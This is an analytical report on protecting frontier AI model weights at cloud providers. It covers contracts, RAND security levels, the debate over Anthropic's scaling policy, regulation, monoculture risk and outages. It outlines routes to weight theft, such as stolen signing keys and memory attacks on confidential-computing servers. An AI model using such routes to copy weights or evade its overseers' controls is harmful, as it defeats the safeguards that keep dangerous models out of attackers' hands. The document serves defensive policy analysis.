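Even when an AI developer uses encryption and protected hardware, the cloud provider guards the building, hires the technicians and decides when to tell customers about a breach. The developer can ask for contractual promises on these points. Developers have often publicly promised to protect their model weights, and they may not be able to keep those promises without the provider's help.

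### What a cloud customer is owed

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each promise in their standard data-protection terms to notify customers of a breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. EU data protection law uses the same phrase for companies that process personal data on a customer's behalf, but doesn't define it as a number of hours. After Midnight Blizzard stole Microsoft's email, some customers waited more than five months to hear that their messages were among those taken.

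The EU notification duty covers only personal data. Staff email contains plenty of it, but model weights are a long list of numbers, and lawyers could dispute whether they contain any. A developer that wants prompt notice of a breach affecting its weights should therefore name them in the contract.

An AI developer should also ask its cloud provider to report breaches that have not yet touched the developer's own data. Storm-0558 held a key that could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox, but it entered mailboxes at only 22 organisations. A promise to report breaches of a customer's data would not have required Microsoft to tell its other Exchange Online customers, who also needed to know that someone had the key.

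Standard customers generally receive reports from the provider's outside auditors and cannot inspect the systems themselves. Some terms go further on staff access, such as the guarantee in AWS's service terms that its employees have no access to customers' machines on its Nitro system. If AWS broke that guarantee, the customer would have a legal claim, but the guarantee would not stop an intruder.

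A developer's claim against its cloud provider over a stolen model might not be worth much. AWS's standard agreement caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. Storing a model of a few terabytes costs very little, so the cap could be tiny compared with the cost of training it. Compensation also couldn't get the stolen copy back.

Developers that spend billions of dollars can presumably negotiate better terms, but they and their providers keep most of the terms secret. Those reported from Anthropic's share filing cover minimum payments and the grounds for leaving, such as a material breach of contract that the supplier fails to fix. They do not specify how quickly a supplier must report an intrusion or how much it would owe for one.

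### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe their security using RAND's five-level scale. RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which attackers could use each. It defined each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop, and gave each a benchmark, the minimum measures that experts thought necessary.

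| Level | Attackers a system should stop | Some benchmark measures that involve suppliers or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A cloud provider's data centres |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres; a review of suppliers' security |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Suppliers about as secure as the developer; routine sweeps for hidden devices |
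| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; FedRAMP's "High" standard |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; a completely isolated network |

RAND does not present the benchmarks as a complete standard. A developer could adopt every measure at a level and still fail to stop the attackers, or stop them without adopting every measure. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Beyond that, some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Whether a developer has reached level 4 is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

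In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet possible and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The draft level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

RAND's level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state groups, so level 3 security isn't designed for the groups behind the Microsoft breaches. If OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in December 2026, as the Financial Times reported, they might have stopped some state attacks, but by RAND's standards they could not have relied on doing so.

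#### Which level a developer on a rented cloud can claim

RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers, not their suppliers, but it lists suppliers as one route by which thieves can reach model weights. It also warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weaknesses elsewhere. If a developer protects its own research systems to level 4, but a partner that serves the model to customers protects its machines only to level 2, professional criminals could steal the partner's copy of the weights.

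A developer can therefore claim a security level no higher than that of the weakest host that can read its model weights. Any host that runs the model on ordinary machines can read them. Security failings matter much less at a host that stores only an encrypted file and never receives the key.

At level 1, renting from a large cloud provider gives the customer protections that it would struggle to build itself. At higher levels, the developer also needs evidence about the provider, which is harder to obtain. Level 4 includes a FedRAMP requirement, for example, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found gaps in FedRAMP's rules on signing keys. A provider could have met those rules and still had weaknesses like those that Storm-0558 used.

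RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Layers that look separate on a cloud platform may depend on the same component. If the provider's identity service authenticates the person who opens the VPN, the person who approves access and the person who reads the file, a stolen signing key could defeat all three checks. A developer should count these checks as one layer against an intrusion at the provider, even if they work as three against a stolen password.

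### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 policy

In 2025 some critics and employees of Anthropic disagreed about whether a cloud provider's own staff counted among the attackers the company had promised to resist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, set out the safeguards the company's models needed as they became more capable. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

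Anthropic's list of attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with resources like a state's.

A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Before May 2025 the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the change as a minor revision and gives the company's reasons in its changelog. At this level, Anthropic was mainly worried about many people getting help with biological and similar weapons from an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to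 happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

#### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. He published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. His argument had four steps:

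1. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and had made no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers could use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the weights were probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to get at the machines. The company also ran the access logs, so it could hide the visit.
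4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had itself described what a data centre would need to prevent this, and most of those protections were not standard practice.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, whether or not that attacker was likely to try, and that a safety policy is of little use if outsiders can't rely on its wording. He thought such a theft was unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6%. He also didn't think Anthropic's choice of hosts was especially reckless.

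#### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. The policy partly supports him, because it required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. But the same protections may not work equally well there, because Anthropic has less control over a partner's building. Anthropic's plans for the standard, published in October 2024, included regular audits of its cloud environments to find misconfigurations, which would catch Anthropic's mistakes more reliably than a provider's.

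Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made a different argument. He said the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario, because people with authorised access at a provider were insiders in the normal security sense. Companies find it hard to defend against such people, and already have their own reasons to keep the group small and trustworthy. He added that Anthropic's main aim with the standard was to keep dangerous models from individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that he did not think possible theft by a large cloud company added much to that danger.

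That is a good reason for a policy to leave out cloud companies, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's policy did, because the same reasoning would leave out most corporate espionage teams, which Anthropic had expressly included. The footnote on insiders was also attached to the words "internal employees", but it defined insiders by their access to machines that process weights, which a provider's technicians may well have. Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100.

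Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and did not know why the footnote referred to systems. He counted a provider's employees who could reach the machines, but were not authorised to access the weights, among the attackers Anthropic had promised to resist. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this was not his decision and he did not know all the details.

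By then the two men disagreed mainly about whether those employees could get the weights out. One commenter cited AWS's Nitro system and NCC Group's outside review of it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

The evidence supports each of them on a different kind of attack. Nitro's design is good evidence that it would stop an administrator working remotely. Memory attacks published in 2025 show that someone who can open a server may defeat even some hardware built for confidential computing. But a thief inside a provider would have to do this on enough machines to assemble the whole model, without colleagues noticing. Anthropic has not published enough about its hosts for outsiders to judge how hard that would be.

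The dispute concerned a provider that turns against its customer, but in the documented breaches the provider was also a victim of the intruders. The policy was clearer about intrusions of that kind. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against a criminal group that broke into a provider to steal Claude's weights, but the policy did not cover a state group that did the same in order to target Anthropic, regardless of who owned the machines.

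### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, does not mention cloud hosts and no longer states which attackers Anthropic must withstand, so Habryka's charge would be much harder to make against it. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. In its separate safety roadmap, it says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers but cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness" against future ones.

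Anthropic's new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and RAND's security level 4 appears only in the recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly that level of security once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. For the second case, Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of AI development, but does not commit to reaching level 4.

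Anthropic's reason is that one careful developer can't make the world safe, and if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics reply that this leaves the company to judge its own conduct. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. The criticism has some force for security too, because a promise to improve protections is harder to break than a promise to stop named attackers.

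In a recommendation that bears directly on Habryka's scenario, Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and host Claude. If they joined such a regime, Anthropic could reasonably stop planning for theft by their executives, but it would still have to plan for intruders in their systems.

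Some of the remaining commitments could help outsiders find out about security at hosts:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships.
- The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which describes its security measures and any notable changes to them.
- Roughly once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This does not test whether the security works.
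- Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

Anthropic may remove details from the public reports to meet contractual obligations to other companies. A provider's confidentiality terms could therefore keep readers from learning facts they need about that provider. Outside reviewers see nearly everything, so their published comments would be better evidence than the public report alone.

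The reports do disclose some failures at suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that some workers at its data-labeling companies had obtained an API key through a flaw and used it on models outside their job, including Mythos. This is probably the incident that the press reported in April. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Nobody took model weights. The August report gave the details about four months after the tip that exposed the problem, so such reports are useful for checking a company's record but too slow to serve as a warning.

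### How Google DeepMind uses the same scale

Google DeepMind also ties its security to RAND's levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which matches safeguards to dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this part of the framework 63%, praising the company for explaining its choices but criticising the phrase "generally aligned with" RAND's levels as vague.

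Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in the benchmarks. This lets the company choose better measures as technology changes, but it also makes the claim harder to test, particularly for a developer's suppliers. An auditor can check whether a data centre has routine sweeps or confidential computing, but would find it much harder to judge whether the whole arrangement would stop an industrial spy.

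The company recommended level 2 for models that could give a certain amount of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, or organised criminal groups that make a target a priority. For models that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommended level 4, but stressed that the whole field would have to adopt it. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026. Both companies therefore treat protection against leading state groups as a shared effort, and neither has promised to achieve it alone.

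Google owns its data centres, so it can impose these levels on them without negotiating with a landlord. When Google hosts Claude or OpenAI's models, Anthropic or OpenAI has to assess Google's security as a supplier.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. In this duty, "providers" means the AI developers, not the cloud companies. A developer that rents machines is therefore responsible for the security of infrastructure that someone else owns. The article that creates this duty does not mention cloud companies or explain how to divide the work with them.

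Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. The code defines "state-of-the-art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted by METR, 2025, an organisation that evaluates AI models). Signatories must also specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, much as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy. A signatory that lists insiders or industrial spies ought to say whether it includes those at its cloud hosts, to avoid the argument that Anthropic had with Habryka.

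The code also gives developers five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to report it to the EU's AI Office. If intruders copy weights through the cloud provider's own systems, the developer may not find out until the provider tells it.

Cloud companies have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Where appropriate, they must also tell affected customers without undue delay, but this duty has no fixed deadline. A European regulator could therefore learn of an intrusion at a cloud company before the AI developers that use its cloud do.

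California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. As enacted, the law counts unauthorised access to weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would therefore probably not have to report a spy who copied a model from a rented machine and kept it quiet.

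In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule that counts any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This definition is better because a warning would be most useful to the authorities before the thief used the model. However, California's law puts its duties on developers, and Anthropic's definition likewise refers to incidents involving a developer's covered models. A cloud company that found signs of such a theft would have to tell the developer only if their contract or another law required it.

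## What happens when several developers share one provider

The leading AI developers rent from the same few cloud providers, so one intrusion at Microsoft, Google or Amazon could expose several developers' models at once. Security researchers have debated since the early 2000s whether this kind of shared dependence makes everyone less safe.

### The monoculture argument

In farming, a monoculture is a crop of genetically similar plants, which one disease can wipe out. Two biologists compared computers running the same software to such a crop in a 2002 letter, according to ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) used the comparison to argue against Microsoft's dominance. A computer industry association that had warned about Microsoft during the 1990s antitrust proceedings published the paper, but said that the seven researchers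 had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and colleagues started from Microsoft's share of the market. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002, so a flaw in one home computer was usually present in nearly all of them. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because the next machine very likely ran the same software. Spare computers protect against random faults, but they do not help if they share the same flaw and an attack can reach them all. They concluded that only a variety of operating systems would limit the damage, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

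Common products also attract more attacks. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk from popularity and faster infection the "monoculture penalty".

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later had doubts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still thought monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims.
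- Variety is expensive. Experts who lock down one system can protect it far better than less expert staff can protect two.
- Two or three systems provide little variety, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through whichever part is weakest.

Bradner (2004) argued that a company would struggle to find more than three operating systems to choose from. An AI developer that wants a very large cloud also has about three choices.

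*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposed a compromise in which everyone uses the same software but an automatic process varies its details from machine to machine, so an attack prepared for one may fail on another. A cloud provider could similarly run one identity service with a separate signing key for each customer. That would limit the damage from a stolen key, but not from a flaw in the shared code, such as the one Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025.

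#### How a cloud differs from a million PCs

Schneier's first objection is weaker for a cloud. Each Windows user ran their own copy of the software behind their own defences, whereas Entra ID's customers all depend on one service that Microsoft runs. Customers can still add their own barriers, such as private network links to storage, but an attacker who can forge tokens doesn't need to find each customer's unpatched machines.

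However, a cloud provider can repair everyone's service at once. Geer and colleagues noted that the Slammer worm was able to spread six months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used, because many people had not installed the patch. After Mollema reported the flaw he had found, Microsoft fixed it for its customers worldwide within three days.

*CyberInsecurity* also gives a reason to rely on a well-guarded provider. Geer and colleagues worried mostly about ordinary users' computers. They thought a society could protect a few unique, valuable targets by concentrating skilled people around them. A provider's signing system is such a target, and few AI developers could assemble a team as large as the one that guards it. But Storm-0558 still obtained one of Microsoft's keys, so a provider's resources protect its customers only if it uses them on the right things. Securosis'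 *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) argued that much of the 2003 argument had depended on Microsoft's poor security culture, and that this culture had since improved. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board found the culture inadequate, and by then far more depended on Microsoft.

### Four developers and a 2% risk

The monoculture argument tends to combine two questions that a hypothetical example can separate. Suppose four developers each keep their weights with a cloud provider, and each provider has a 2% chance per year of an intrusion serious enough to expose all the weights it holds. Nobody has measured this risk. Counting all the weights as exposed is also pessimistic, since Storm-0558 entered only a small fraction of the mailboxes it could have opened.

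If all four developers share one provider, there is a 2% chance that an intruder exposes all of them, and a 98% chance that none is exposed.

If each of the four developers has its own provider and the intrusions are independent, the chance that all four are exposed is 0.02⁴, or 0.000016%. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

| Where the four developers keep weights | At least one developer exposed | All four exposed | Average number exposed per year |
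|---|---|---|---|
| All at one shared provider | 2% | 2% | 0.08 |
| Each at its own provider | 7.8% | 0.000016% | 0.08 |
| All at the same three providers | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.24 |

Using separate providers makes it less likely that all the developers are victims together, but more likely that at least one is. It does not reduce the average number of victims.

Which of these is worse depends on what the theft would lead to. A terrorist group that wanted help with a weapon would need only one capable enough model, and would gain little from copies of three similar ones. If that is the main concern, the four developers are safer together at one provider. A government might instead worry that a foreign state could take every leading model and all the research behind them in a single operation, or that all of its country's developers would have to stop work and investigate at the same time. In that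 case it would prefer them to use different providers.

The third row is closest to what developers do now. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their models through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so an intrusion at any one of the three could expose both companies if the provider's systems hold a copy of each model. This arrangement has the drawbacks of the other two, because each developer is exposed to three providers instead of one and shares all three with the other developer.

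#### Unequal and linked risks

The example gives every provider the same 2% risk. If the four developers left a large provider for separate smaller ones with a 5% risk each, the chance that at least one was exposed would be about 18.5%. The monoculture penalty favors separate providers, because a provider that holds four developers' weights is a more attractive target than one that holds a single developer's. But sharing would be more likely to expose at least one developer only if the extra attention from attackers raised the shared provider's risk from 2% to above 7.8%, nearly four times as high. There is no good data for either adjustment.

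The assumption of independence is more doubtful. The same state groups attack several providers, and a method that works against one may work against another. Midnight Blizzard was inside the email systems of both Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise in late 2023. Cloud providers also use some of the same processors, open-source software and outside vendors. AI models that are better at hacking could raise the risk for all of them at once.

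Even a small link between the risks greatly raises the chance that all four developers are exposed. Suppose each provider's yearly risk is still 2%, but includes a 0.5% chance of one event, such as a flaw in a widely used processor, that exposes every provider. The chance that all four developers are exposed rises from 0.000016% to about 0.5%, roughly 30,000 times higher. The chance that at least one is exposed falls only from 7.8% to about 6.4%. Figures such as 0.000016% are therefore useful for showing the direction of an effect, but not as estimates.

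### Copies at several providers

The same arithmetic applies to one developer that copies its weights to several providers. In the example, the yearly chance of exposure rises from 2% with one provider to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, with three, because an intruder needs to succeed at only one of them.

Availability improves for the same reason. Suppose each provider is out of service for 0.1% of the year, or almost nine hours. If the outages are independent, all three are down together for only a billionth of the year, about 0.03 seconds. The developer can keep serving customers as long as one copy is working, but a thief can steal the model if any one copy is poorly guarded.

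A developer could avoid part of this trade-off for weights that it only stores. It could put an encrypted copy at each of three providers and split the decryption key into three pieces, any two of which can rebuild it. An intruder at one provider would get an unreadable file. In the example, the chance of intrusions at two or more providers in a year is about 0.12%, compared with 2% for a single ordinary copy. The developer could still recover its model if one provider failed.

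Keeping a model encrypted doesn't work for a copy that answers customers, because the machines have to decrypt it to run it. A developer that serves its model from three clouds therefore has to protect it in three places.

### What three outages showed

Cloud outages are much more common than known intrusions at cloud providers, and developers often report them. These reports show which suppliers a developer depends on, sometimes including ones it has never announced. The table is based on the developers' own status notices.

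| Date | Developer | What failed | Cause the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Anthropic | File uploads, and some requests to all models | Google Cloud outage |
| 12 June 2025 | OpenAI | Single sign-on and other logins | Trouble at several outside internet providers |
| 20 October 2025 | OpenAI | Logins and text-message codes | None |
| 20 October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude.ai, for about eight minutes | A faulty software release of its own |
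| 5 June 2026 | OpenAI | Logins with Microsoft personal accounts | None |

#### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 29 May 2025 Google added new code to Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services against customers' quotas and policies. Google released the code one region at a time, according to its incident report, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June someone made such a change. It spread to every region, and Service Control crashed around the world.

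The failure prevented Google's identity and access system from authorising requests, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company. BTW Media, citing Google's report, says the fault did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running, but identity, storage and many other services returned errors. A customer's machines could be working normally and still be unable to fetch a file. Google's status page was also down, so the company did not post its first report until about an hour after the crashes began, according to a copy of Google's account kept by Ventrata, a Google customer.

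Anthropic started reporting errors at 18:23 UTC, 38 minutes after Google's problems began. *Elevated errors on the API, Console and Claude.ai* (IsDown, 2025), a monitoring service's copy of Anthropic's notices, shows that Anthropic soon attributed the errors to Google Cloud. Image and file uploads stopped. Anthropic at first expected text requests to work, but half an hour later it reported more errors on requests to all its models. It declared the incident over at 20:55.

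Anthropic already rented from both Amazon and Google, yet it lost part of its service. Using several providers protects a developer from an outage only if one can take over another's work. If each does a different job, such as storing uploads, a failure at any of them can interrupt the service. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock may have fared better, since AWS said Bedrock stayed up, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also lists the chatbot company Character AI and several suppliers of AI programming tools among those affected.

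OpenAI's notices in IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025) do not name Google. OpenAI might have depended on Google's login system or on another company that did. Cloudflare, for example, said that a few of its services ran on Google Cloud and had failed.

#### AWS, October 2025

In October 2025, AWS's most popular region, Northern Virginia, had an outage that lasted about 14 and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a defect in the automatic system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Programs could not find the database, and other AWS services that relied on it also failed, including the one that starts new rented machines.

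OpenAI reported login problems at 08:39 UTC on 20 October and signs of recovery at 09:43, according to IsDown's *Single Sign On (SSO) login issues* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the database errors ended at 2:40 a.m. Pacific time (09:40 UTC). OpenAI did not mention AWS, but the three-minute gap between the two recoveries is strong circumstantial evidence that its logins depended on AWS, directly or through a supplier. OpenAI did not announce its large AWS contract until two weeks later, so a list of its computing contracts at the time would have missed this dependence.

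Outages that overlap don't necessarily share a cause. Claude.ai went down the same day, while AWS was still having trouble, but the service recovered after Anthropic reversed a faulty release of its own software, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic was still looking for the underlying cause when it closed the incident.

#### A sign-in failure in 2026

For about 70 minutes in June 2026, people could not log in to OpenAI's products with Microsoft personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Users unable to sign in using Microsoft personal accounts* (2026). The fault could have been at either company, since the login depended on both. An attacker who could forge tokens for Microsoft personal accounts might be able to use the same connection to enter users' OpenAI accounts.

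These outages show how far a single mistake can spread. Google's regions are in separate buildings with separate power, but they failed together because one policy system served them all. An intruder who controlled a system like that might also be able to affect every region. However, an outage does not expose anyone's data, and none of these events shows that an intruder could have followed the same route.

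### How financial regulators supervise cloud providers

Banks have a similar problem, since many rent from the same few cloud providers. Regulators in the EU and the UK now have powers over the providers as well as the banks.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which technology suppliers are critical to finance. They consider how many important institutions depend on a supplier, what would happen if it failed, and how easily customers could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

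One of the authorities then takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to security. A supplier that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but a supplier that rejects one has to explain why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the supplier. Banks must also keep a register of their technology contracts, plan how they would leave an important supplier, and consider whether they rely too much on any one supplier.

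The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators supervise designated firms under rules that took effect in January 2025. These firms must test how they would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms they serve. Regulators can restrict or ban a designated firm's sales to the financial sector. The rules did not cover AWS when it failed in October 2025 because the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

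### Whether AI developers need something similar

The best argument for extending this kind of oversight is that a regulator can inspect what customers can't. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this at Microsoft, but only with the company's cooperation. An overseer with legal powers could check every year how each large provider protects its signing keys.

The financial rules exist partly because a bank's collapse harms people who had no say in its choice of cloud. The theft of a dangerous AI model might also harm people who had no say in the developer's choice. The developer and its provider would bear only part of that harm, so they may spend less on preventing it than the public would want. A notification rule like the UK's would also help if it covered every developer that uses an affected service.

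Opponents can argue that, while there are thousands of financial firms, there are only a few frontier developers, and these spend enough to negotiate their own inspection rights. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see the contracts. A new regime would also overlap with the financial one, because banks and AI developers use many of the same identity and storage services. It might be cheaper to let the existing overseers share their findings. Those findings would be valuable to attackers, though, and sharing them would create more places to steal them from.

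Another objection is that official approval does not guarantee good security. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme, had gaps in its coverage of signing keys. An AI regime would need inspectors who understand token signing and confidential computing, and such people are scarce.

The financial model fits AI worst in its concern with concentration. DORA asks banks to weigh the benefits of using several suppliers, and *CyberInsecurity* proposed a 50% limit that would have forced customers to use more than one. A second supplier mostly protects a bank against outages, but it may give attackers another place to steal an AI developer's weights. A rule requiring a backup supplier would therefore have to let developers comply by storing an encrypted copy of the weights there without the key.
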